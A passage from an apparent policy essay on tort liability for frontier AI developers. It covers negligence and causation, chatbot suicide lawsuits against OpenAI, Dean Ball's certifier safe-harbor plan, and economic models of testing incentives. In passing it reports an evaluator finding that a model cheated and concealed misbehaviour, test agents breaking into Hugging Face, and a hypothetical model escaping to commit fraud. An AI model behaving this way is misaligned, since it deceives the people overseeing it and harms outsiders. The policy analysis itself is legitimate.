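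Even complete logs would not show whether a test before release would have revealed the same ability. The patients could ask an expert to repeat the required test under better conditions, much as the plaintiffs' expert did with the pajamas in *Gryc*. The expert would need the version of the model the developer released, because a later update might behave differently. To avoid hindsight, the expert should use only tools and techniques available at the time.

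If the model then completed the attack in 30 of 50 runs, the result would be persuasive, but if it succeeded only once, the developer could say that a reasonable test might have missed it. An estimate as uncertain as METR's 71 hours would help neither side much. The developer would probably hire its own expert, who might use another harness and get a different answer. The jury would then have to decide which expert's conditions were closer to those a careful tester would have used.

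### Showing that the finding would have changed the release

The patients must also show that the poor test caused their injuries. Ramakrishnan explains that the careless part of a defendant's conduct must have caused the harm, a requirement some scholars call tortious-aspect causation. A developer is not liable for the poor test if it would have released the same model, with the same safeguards, after a good one.

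Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this requirement will often defeat claims by people injured by AI. He argues that models are so opaque that it may be hard to link a missing test to a harmful output, and he would hold developers strictly liable instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would block a whole class of deserving claims. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi, who later wrote *Desiano*, went further. He thought a jury could find that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

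Courts may hold a defendant fully liable without proof that its failure probably caused the harm. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The appeals court required the shipowner to pay full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would probably have saved him.

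In the hospital case, the developer's written safety policy might supply the missing evidence of causation. If the policy committed the developer to withholding any model that could carry out such an attack, the patients could argue that a better test would have kept this one off the market. If it committed the developer only to extra safeguards, they would have to show that those safeguards would probably have stopped this criminal. The developer might also argue that the criminal would have used a rival company's model anyway. That argument will become stronger as more companies release models with the same abilities.

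The developer could say that it would have ignored a bad result and released the model unchanged. That argument might help on causation, but it would be dangerous to make to a jury. Ramakrishnan similarly thinks that developers would invite punitive damages if they defended a release by saying they could not reduce the risk of egregious behaviour.

He also notes that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A passed evaluation could therefore help the developer on causation as well as on breach. If the pass makes the developer's carelessness debatable, a judge has less reason to excuse a gap in the patients' proof of causation.

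### Testing records in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Testing records already feature in lawsuits over chatbots. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to do it. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims negligence and strict product liability, both for the product's design and for a failure to warn.

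According to Ramakrishnan's summary of their original complaint, the parents allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. TIME reports that the family's lawyers also criticise a change in the model's guidelines. In 2022 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, but before GPT-4o's launch the company instructed it to stay in the conversation without encouraging or enabling self-harm.

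OpenAI denied liability, citing its evaluations. In its November 2025 answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the company said it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including tests concerning users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing". It pointed to its published safety scorecard as proof. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said he had broken its terms of service. It claimed he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, years before he used it.

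In its answer, OpenAI uses the pass as evidence of care, as the ordinary negligence rule allows. If the claim goes to trial, the pass's value as evidence should depend on what the tests covered. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents would want to know whether OpenAI had tested conversations lasting many weeks, because a model might answer a single dangerous question safely and still respond badly late in a long exchange.

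The parents would have the same trouble proving causation as the hospital's patients. Even if OpenAI did cut its testing to a week, they would have to persuade the jury that longer testing would have revealed the problem and led OpenAI to change the model. The allegation that Altman overruled his safety staff could weaken that argument, because it suggests that he might have overruled a bad result as well. But it could also support punitive damages.

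Other plaintiffs have made similar claims about GPT-4o. The executor of Suzanne Adams's estate sued after her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and, according to Ramakrishnan, that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about a single week of testing and quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The number of complaints does not make the allegation more likely to be true, especially if the lawyers are relying on the same few public accounts.

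None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately, and *Raine* does not appear to have gone to trial as of early October 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the Adams case has joined a dozen others in a consolidated state proceeding. In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit by Soelberg's estate continue, but his ruling concerned its overlap with the Adams case. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists other cases, including one over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

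Settlements may delay an answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a different company's chatbot, the trial court refused to dismiss the claims, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In every case Ramakrishnan examined about a model's dangerous behaviour, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. None said that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. The quality of developers' testing is therefore likely to remain in dispute.

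### Who can testify

To challenge a test, the patients would probably need an expert witness who knows how to elicit a frontier model's abilities. Ramakrishnan warns that such witnesses may be hard to find. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main independent testing organisations and make up most of their staff. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these people still own shares or options in those companies and have friends there. Testers also depend on the companies to give them access to models voluntarily, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

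He does not count these ties, and a tie does not make someone dishonest. METR, his example, employs former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, yet it reported that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Even so, its evaluation shows how much a developer can control. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

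The patients could still call such a tester to testify, and the developer's lawyers could not easily dismiss the tester as an amateur, because the developer had chosen them to test its models. But the tester might refuse to help for fear of losing access to future models. An expert with no ties to the industry would be freer to criticise the developer but might never have tested an unreleased frontier model. If so, the developer's lawyers would tell the jury.

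### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would let some injured people do without such an expert. If a plaintiff proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the malfunction would be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to reach the jury. The jury could then find the developer careless without further proof, though it would not have to. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

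The idea adapts an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, under which a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from carelessness. Many states already have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. For AI, Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model, acting much as a human agent would, did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. It could also ask whether the model violated a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A chatbot encouraging a user's suicide would be a malfunction under either definition.

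Ramakrishnan expects that many such plaintiffs could eventually find evidence of carelessness anyway, but he worries that the cost and uncertainty of doing so would discourage some from suing and force others to accept smaller settlements. One objection is that plaintiffs who don't need to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate it, so the public may learn less about how companies test. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He adds that plaintiffs would still look for damaging records, because these can increase punitive damages, and cites the allegations in *Raine* as an example.

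Under the basic version of the malfunction rule, the developer could offer a passed evaluation to persuade the jury not to infer carelessness. Under the stronger version, uncertainty about the test would hurt the developer instead of the plaintiff, so if nobody could say whether one week of testing was enough, the developer would lose on that question. The plaintiff would still have to prove the injury and its cause, so the rule would not remove every difficulty that a weak test creates.

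The rule would fit *Raine* better than the hospital case. If the model planned and carried out the intrusion largely by itself, the patients could argue that it did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If it only explained some code to a criminal who then directed every step, the developer would argue that the model had worked normally and the criminal had misused it. The patients would then still have to prove, probably through an expert, that the developer should have tested with better tools.

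## Arguments for giving certified testing legal protection

Suits like *Raine* let a jury decide whether a developer tested enough, and the jury may hear from few independent experts. Supporters of legal protection for certified testing would rather have specialists decide this before anyone gets hurt. They also argue that fear of lawsuits keeps useful products off the market and discourages companies from looking for dangers.

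### Dean Ball's proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a detailed plan. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, and the plan resembles the first version of that bill, before its author removed the liability shield. It would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
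2. Each certifier writes its own safety and security standards, including model evaluations. A developer can apply to any certifier or to none.
3. The certifier audits each client once a year and can withdraw protection from one that doesn't comply.
4. A certified developer has a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless.
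5. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licences. If it revokes a licence because the certifier was negligent, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection.

*Putting private governance into action*, a post on Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the plan "all upside" for developers, who can stay out or leave whenever they like, though they lose the liability shield if they leave.

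Ball's exceptions are wider than those in the first SB 813, which covered only intentional misconduct, but people hurt by ordinary carelessness would still have no claim. The attack in the hospital case is plainly misuse by someone else. If a certifier had accepted the developer's weak test, the patients would lose their case unless they could show that relying on the test was at least grossly negligent.

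Ball also offers milder versions. The safe harbor could cover only harm below a set level, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, developers would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This is the opposite of Illinois SB 3444, which would protect developers only from suits over the largest disasters. Developers could also get a presumption against every tort claim instead of a safe harbor, though Ball thinks some companies might not join for so small a reward.

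One of Ball's main sources is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023); Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, governments license private regulators, and every company in the market must choose one. The government sets the results that regulators must achieve, so they compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public. Ball makes joining voluntary and lets certifiers set the initial standards. He suggests that lawmakers could later set targets, such as a limit on harmful incidents, once they have enough data. Such data would be of little use for judging how well certifiers prevent catastrophes, since a lax certifier and a strict one might both go ten years without one.

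### Shopping for a lax certifier

Competition among certifiers should keep prices down and encourage new methods, but it also lets a developer look for the least demanding one. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under schemes like this, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It reports that Connecticut is trying a milder version. Under a 2026 law, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five certifiers, and certification by one of them would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

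Ball's safeguard is that all of a certifier's clients lose their legal protection when its licence is revoked. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and one of B's poorly supervised models causes major harm. The commission revokes the certifier's licence, and A loses its protection too, although its own models harmed nobody. A company that foresees this has a reason to avoid a certifier known for careless clients.

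The rule deters companies only if they believe the commission would use it. Ball calls it a "blunt instrument" and expects it to be used only against serious misconduct for that reason. *Regulatory Markets* stresses that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic, which requires a government with enough expertise to judge private regulators' results.

The threat of revoking a certifier's licence is less credible when there are few frontier developers. Clark and Hadfield warned in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. If most developers chose the same lax certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a government that wanted the industry to grow would hesitate to do so. Developers might even choose that certifier because its size protected it from revocation,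 which is the opposite of what Ball intends. Witnesses in Michigan described the same reluctance among federal agencies that dealt with deceptive drug companies.

Clark and Hadfield also foresaw that a shocking accident could create political pressure to replace private regulators altogether. A commission might therefore tolerate mediocre testing for years and then overreact.

Giving careful clients a few months to find another certifier could make it easier to revoke a lax certifier's licence. But companies would then have less reason to avoid lax certifiers in the first place. Revocation might also come too late for people already injured. Ball's paper doesn't specify whether they could sue after revocation, though he mentioned retroactive liability as an option in a reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional.

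It is also unclear who would run the certifiers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, asks whether AI companies' employees would leave to found certifiers or whether existing institutions would take most of the work. Ball expects some expertise to come from the industry. To limit conflicts of interest, he suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

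### Customers' misuse and the developer's own use

Ball limits the shield to misuse because he regards AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. If someone defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, but a power company is liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire. Ball thinks intelligence has so many uses that a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. He imagines a world of apelike humans, one of whom finds a spring whose water gives people full intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything people then do with their minds.

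He adds that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, which will often be the developer even if another company built the harmful product. He also expects liability for misuse to amount to strict liability for developers that publish model weights, because a court could always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer.

The comparison with platforms is limited because governments heavily regulate many of those industries, as Ball acknowledges. It supports a shield only if the certifiers are demanding enough to replace that regulation. Ramakrishnan also points out that courts can already limit negligence suits that would suppress an activity's wider benefits, for example by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care in that kind of case.

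Readers on Hyperdimensional questioned Ball about injured bystanders. One argued that a contract can divide risk between a developer and its customer, but not with a stranger who never agreed to it, such as one of a hospital customer's patients. If the law denies the stranger a claim, the loss stays with someone who could not have prevented it. Another reader worried that the person who misused the model might be unable to pay.

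Ball replied that contracts help with some harms to third parties and that such harms get too much attention. He also cited research casting doubt on whether tort liability makes companies take precautions. If the research is right, lawsuits are a poor way to prevent accidents, but the patients would still need compensation for their injuries.

Ball's safe harbor excludes harm from a developer's own use of a model. He gives the example of a model that escapes during a test at OpenAI and starts defrauding people online, and he thinks the company should probably be liable. A similar incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safe harbor would not have covered OpenAI, because the break-in resulted from its own testing and involved no misuse by a customer.

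Ball wants oversight to cover a company's internal models and research practices as well as its products, so certifiers could still examine such tests. But a developer that kept its strongest model in-house would gain little from protection against liability for customers' misuse. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports Ball's vision as long as AI develops in a market, where such incentives work.

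AI agents also make misuse harder to define. If the criminal in the hospital case had given the model only a vague goal and the model had chosen the target itself, the developer would emphasise the criminal's role to stay within the safe harbor, whereas under SB 3444 it might do the opposite.

### Expertise and predictability

Ball argues that without new legislation, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will write the first real standards for developers, and that the issues they address will depend on which accidents happen to reach court. He fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back while it competes with China. A certifier could instead publish its requirements in advance, so developers would know what they had to do. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) raises the same concern about inexpert judges, but also warns of "accountability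 theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer.

Ball also relies on the history of American tort law. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes malpractice insurance rates that rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and vaccine makers that closed or left the American market. He also objects to a San Francisco jury's verdict for Dewayne Johnson, a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. The jury awarded him $289 million, later reduced to $21 million, although the EPA considered Roundup unlikely to cause cancer. The Supreme Court has since accepted a version of that objection in *Durnell*, but the Court relied on an agency that had studied the particular risk for decades, and a new private certifier would have no such record.

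In his framework, he adds that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches victims, while the federal vaccine injury program delivers an estimated 85%. Those figures are a good argument for a compensation fund but do little to justify a safe harbor, under which the hospital's patients would receive nothing from the developer.

A writer in The Dispatch points out a paradox in the argument from predictability: the scheme depends on the legal unpredictability it is meant to fix. Developers would join mainly because they fear unpredictable courts. If courts gradually settled what careful testing requires, the shield would be worth less and fewer developers would pay for certification.

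One of Ball's critics on Hyperdimensional accepted that following a standard is evidence of care, but saw no reason to make it conclusive before anyone knew what the standard required. The critic was discussing a version in which the industry set its own standards, and expected compliance with them to become a formality. The critic much preferred a combination of public and private oversight, which Ball had also suggested. The argument from expertise therefore depends heavily on how closely the commission supervises certifiers.

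### A model of when lawsuits should end

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, turn the argument about unpredictable courts into a mathematical model. Viscusi and colleagues had made a related case for drugs. In the model, some products are safe and others are unsafe. Precautions make no difference to a safe product, but they reduce the danger of an unsafe one by enough to justify their cost. Events then happen in this order:

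1. A regulator classifies each product as safe or unsafe, sometimes wrongly.
2. The company, which knows the truth, decides whether to sell the product and whether to take precautions.
3. If there is an accident, a court can tell whether the company took precautions, but may misjudge whether the product needed them.

Because courts make mistakes, a company with a safe product might have to pay damages for omitting a pointless precaution. Some companies will therefore not sell at all, which is a loss to society if it would gain more from the product than the maker earns. If makers captured the whole benefit, courts could in theory produce the ideal result without a regulator by making companies pay for all the harm they cause.

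Where regulation is worthwhile, the right amount of protection depends on a comparison. Let *b* be the product's value to society, *p* the chance that an unsafe product causes an accident when its maker takes no precautions, and *h* the harm from that accident. A company whose product the regulator has classified as safe should be exempt from damages if:

*b* ≥ *p* × *h*

Regulatory approval should eliminate damages only if the product is worth having even when it is unsafe and its maker is careless. Otherwise, approval should only reduce them.

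Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth $10 billion to society and that releasing it carelessly creates a 1% chance of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $500 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion and exemption is justified under the formula. If it would cost $2 trillion, the expected harm is $20 billion and some liability should remain.

In both cases, if the regulator wrongly classifies an unsafe product as safe, protection leaves the maker facing damages too low to make precautions worthwhile. Under-elicitation would lead to this mistake. In the hospital case, a certifier that accepted the weak test would remove the developer's financial reason to add safeguards. The model would support exempting every product that regulators classified as safe only if they never made this mistake.

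AI fits some of the assumptions better than others:

| Assumption in the model | How well AI fits |
|---|---|
| Society gains more from the product than the maker does | Plausible, but one model adds less if rivals already sell similar ones |
| Courts sometimes penalise companies whose products needed no extra precautions | Plausible, given how technical the evidence is |
| The regulator's classification is better than chance | Depends on how hard testers try to elicit the model's abilities |
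| The regulator's own incentives don't distort its decisions | Doubtful if developers choose and pay their certifiers |
| Companies can pay for the harm they cause | Doubtful for a catastrophe |
| A product stays as safe as it was when classified | Often false, since developers update models and users add tools |

Schwartzstein and Shleifer set aside regulators' incentives and companies' inability to pay, two of the main worries about AI. They also find that replacing a court with a regulator that makes the same errors brings no improvement, so a certifier would have to show real expertise.

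Even on their own assumptions, they conclude that preemption "should be quite rare". They suggest vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill as possible candidates, and reject it for aircraft maintenance. An ordinary writing assistant might satisfy their formula, but it is much harder to say whether an AI model that could help attack hospitals would, because nobody has a good estimate of *p*. For products that don't satisfy the formula, their analysis supports reduced damages, somewhat like the state laws that bar only punitive damages for approved drugs.

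### When a finding becomes evidence

According to the argument from concealment, liability can discourage a company from testing even if juries make no mistakes. As Ramakrishnan explains, a company that finds a danger in its own product creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to prove both that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages. The company can cite its testing as proof of reasonable care, but it may still prefer not to test, or to stop investigating when a result looks bad.

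Bad publicity has a similar effect even without a lawsuit, a pattern familiar from litigation over toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI because developers have faced much less pressure to test and disclose than companies in other dangerous industries, where regulators can require both. The problem also matters more in AI because most of the expertise and information needed to understand the newest models is inside the companies that build them.

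His evidence is mainly reasoning about incentives and the experience of other industries, rather than measurements of how AI companies behave. He doesn't assume these companies act only from self-interest, and some publish unwelcome results. OpenAI's system cards, for example, report dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. But outsiders can't tell how many tests a company decided not to run.

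The argument supports protecting the act of testing. For example, a law could stop plaintiffs from using a dangerous result as evidence if the developer promptly reported it to a regulator and fixed the problem before release. Texas already does something similar in actions brought by its attorney general, where companies have a defense if they discover a violation through their own red-teaming.

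Legal protection that depends on a model passing its tests rewards the developer for finding nothing. A developer that discovers its model can attack a hospital may fail certification, lose the protection and hold a record that could be used against it in court. Another developer that never tested with the better tools passes and is protected. Such protection could make concealment more attractive, in addition to any tendency to keep testing at the required minimum.

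Protection for the act of testing also needs a limit. If it covered a developer that found a danger and released the model anyway, injured people would lose evidence like the memorandum in *Gryc*, which showed that Riegel Textile knew of the risk. But if the finding can be used against a developer that releases the model, a company that intends to release regardless would still prefer not to learn of the danger.

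Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to make ignorance more expensive. A developer found liable could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or failed to hire competent, independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if they had hired none. He doubts that any of these measures would be enough, partly because the worst harms could bankrupt the company.

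One of his examples shows how bankruptcy weakens the incentive. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to prevent a disaster that would cause $200 billion in damage:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected loss to the developer if liable | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
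| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for society, but a developer that would be liable whatever it did would choose the basic one, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan uses the example to show that negligence law gives a better incentive, since a developer that takes enough care escapes liability. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $50 million instead of the $60 million expected under the basic one. But if courts accepted only the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose the basic one, because it would otherwise have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

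The same arithmetic limits a voluntary shield like Ball's. The developer in the example would not pay an extra $190 million for certification to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. A certifier that required the comprehensive programme would lose this client unless certification had other benefits, such as a better reputation with customers, which Ball thinks could be valuable.

Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and must empower independent private firms or public officials to check that developers do so competently. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for relying on tort law, saying that detailed regulation might be premature and that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He changed his mind because he now thinks those capabilities are emerging.

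## Whether legal protection would hold testing at the required minimum

If the law required developers to test their models, as Ramakrishnan recommends, a legislature would still have to decide what a pass is worth in court. Critics of legal protection predict that if a pass ends the lawsuit, developers will run the required test and stop there, even if they suspect that a better one would find more. The prediction depends on five claims:

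1. The tests that laws require understate what models can do.
2. Protection depends on passing the required test, not on how hard the developer looked for danger.
3. A developer that already has protection will not pay for further testing.
4. Legislatures and regulators update the required test slowly.
5. Nothing else, such as reputation, insurance or fines, makes up for the lost incentive.

Testing would stay at the required minimum if the second, third and fifth claims are right. That would be dangerous only if the minimum were also weak or out of date. If a law required the best available test and kept that requirement current, developers' failure to do more would matter much less.

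### Weil and Arnold's version

In April 2025, some commentators wanted to protect AI companies from lawsuits if they followed a draft California report's suggestions on transparency and outside evaluation. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, objected that such a safe harbor would be historically unusual, given how little the suggestions demanded. They thought it would greatly weaken companies' incentives to take precautions the law did not expressly require. They did not object to companies offering compliance as evidence of reasonable care, as existing negligence law allows.

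They argue that nobody knows how serious the risks from AI are or which precautions work best, so a legislature cannot list the right precautions in advance. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for those precautions itself, and it usually knows more about its own models than the legislature does.

Weil and Arnold compare AI with climate change. The basic climate science has been clear for decades, but publishing it did not make fossil fuel companies bear the cost of their emissions, as a carbon price would. Governments cannot tax AI risk in the same way because they cannot measure it beforehand, so liability has to make developers bear the cost after harm occurs. The comparison is a good argument against laws that only require disclosure. It is less convincing against a law that stops a developer from releasing a model that fails its evaluation, since that law changes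 what the developer may do.

They also accept that there may be a case for limiting liability in fields like medicine, where injuries are common even when everyone takes care and many defendants would therefore face unjustified claims. They think liability suits extreme risks better because such harms are rare and easy to recognise.

### Shavell's model of liability and regulation

Economists studied the general problem long before it was raised for AI. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using liability and regulation together is "generally socially advantageous". The working paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the mathematics.

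In the model, a company spends an amount *x* on care, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. An accident causes harm *h*. Some companies could cause much more harm than others. Each knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across companies. Society is best off if each company minimises the total of its spending and the harm it can expect to cause:

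*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

If society relies on liability alone, a company considers only what it expects to pay. Let *q* be the chance that someone sues after an accident, and *y* the company's assets. The company then minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The company takes too little care if victims do not always sue or if the harm exceeds its assets.

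If society relies on regulation alone, the regulator has to set one standard for every company because it cannot tell which ones are more dangerous. Its best option is the level of care that suits a company of average danger. Less dangerous companies then spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones too little, and no company exceeds the standard.

When companies face both regulation and liability, each takes the level of care that the regulator requires or the level that the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The more dangerous companies exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability, which spares the safer companies some needless expense.

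A full safe harbor in effect sets *q* at zero for every company that meets the standard, so no company has a reason to exceed it. By Shavell's reasoning, a legislature that grants one should raise the required standard, because liability no longer makes up for a low one. Even with a higher standard, the most dangerous developers would test too little. Illinois SB 3444 instead combined broad protection with only a duty to publish.

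Supporters of protection can also cite the same model. If victims rarely sue, or companies have few assets compared with the harm they could cause, liability leads no company to exceed the standard, even without a safe harbor. Removing liability then does not reduce care, so regulation alone works just as well.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. The first favours liability for frontier AI, since developers know most about their models. The next two favour regulation, since a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer and victims may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model.

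Shavell extends the model to cases where regulators know more than companies. An intelligence agency, for instance, might know what tools criminals are using before any developer does. A required test based on that knowledge could be stronger than the one a developer would choose.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how protection could affect a developer's choice of test. A new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the developer misses the danger, the harm costs $1 billion. If the developer finds it, fixing it costs $100 million. The law requires at least a basic test and forbids the release of a model with a known danger. The developer can choose a $1 million test that detects 40% of dangers, a $5 million test that detects 70%, or a $15 million test that detects 90%.

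Here *q* is the chance that the developer pays for harm from a danger it missed. If it always pays, the basic test has a total expected cost of $65 million: $1 million for the test, $4 million for expected repairs, and $60 million for expected damages. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the developer pays (*q*) | Basic test | Middle test | Deep test | Developer's choice |
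|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 42 | 34 | Deep |
| 0.5 | 35 | 27 | 29 | Middle |
| 0.2 | 17 | 18 | 26 | Basic |
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 24 | Basic |
| Falls with depth: 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 53 | 27 | 25 | Deep |

The first row also gives the cost to society, because someone bears the harm whether or not the developer pays for it. The deep test is therefore the best of the three for society.

If passing any lawful test brings complete protection, *q* is zero and the developer chooses the basic test, because the deep test would cost it $19 million more. Of that, $14 million is the higher price of the test and $5 million is for repairing the additional dangers it would find. Choosing the basic test raises the expected cost to society from $34 million to $65 million.

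But the developer also chooses the basic test when it has no legal protection and only a 20% chance of having to pay. It switches to the middle test when that chance, *q*, rises above about 23%, and to the deep test above 60%. If the real chance is already below 23%, a safe harbor would not make testing worse, though it would take away the compensation that some victims now receive.

In practice, *q* can fall because victims do not discover which model an attacker used, lack an expert witness, or cannot prove that better testing would have changed the release. Limited assets can also reduce expected damages. A developer that is certain to be liable but has only $200 million faces the same expected damages as a richer one that pays in full one time in five. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason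 to care how much larger the harm might be.

The last row resembles what negligence law is supposed to do. A developer that tests thoroughly has a better defense, so it is less likely to pay damages. It chooses the deep test, as it would if it always had to pay, but its expected cost is $25 million instead of $34 million. Injured people bear the $9 million difference without compensation. The incentive is also fragile, because the middle test would have the lower expected cost if the deep test cost $18 million instead of $15 million.

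### Whether the required test must be weak

A legislature can require rigorous tests, as the European Union's AI Act already does by requiring state-of-the-art evaluation. The Act's Code of Practice also directs developers to match the tools of likely attackers. The claim that required tests understate what models can do is much stronger for a statute that only requires developers to test, or to follow a policy they wrote themselves.

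A regulator could also keep a simple test and make the pass mark stricter to allow for what the test misses. This works if the gap between the test score and the model's real ability is fairly stable. But with GPT-6 Astra, the gap between two harnesses varied widely with reasoning effort alone, so a single correction would be too small for some models and too large for others.

Keeping a test current is harder than writing a good one. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that regulators can fall behind fast-moving technology, especially when the companies they regulate have much better information and technical skills. Cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff recount in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that California required companies to report breaches of personal data in 2002, but President Biden did not sign a federal law on reporting cyber incidents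 at critical infrastructure until 2022. For much of that time, the government hoped insurers would collect the data.

Courts are slow too. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a judge writes an opinion others could learn from. But delay does less damage under negligence law, because nobody has to rewrite the standard of care when testing methods improve. A jury that hears a case in 2030 can ask whether a developer used the tools available in 2027. Under a safe harbor, the developer could keep using an old test until someone changed the rule.

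Private certifiers might update their tests faster than a legislature could, and Dean Ball's plan depends partly on their doing so. But a certifier that updated quickly might lose clients to a slower one unless lax certifiers faced a credible threat of losing their licences.

Someone also has to develop the better test. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone does not solve this problem. Safety research benefits companies that did not pay for it, so each company has a reason to do too little. Publicly funded bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can help by publishing elicitation methods that any developer can use.

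### Whether developers would test harder anyway

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that detailed rules give companies a reason to comply but little reason to do more than the rules require. He thinks approval systems have a similar weakness, because they do little to encourage companies to spend more on safety after a regulator approves the product.

Developers' behaviour seems to contradict him. California's SB 53 does not set a level of elicitation, yet OpenAI publishes detailed results and gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol apparently without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI did this while injured people could still sue it, so its conduct shows that some developers exceed the legal minimum under the present rules, not what they would do with a safe harbor. They may test for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as their employees' concerns or a wish to avoid stricter regulation,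 and a safe harbor would not remove those reasons.

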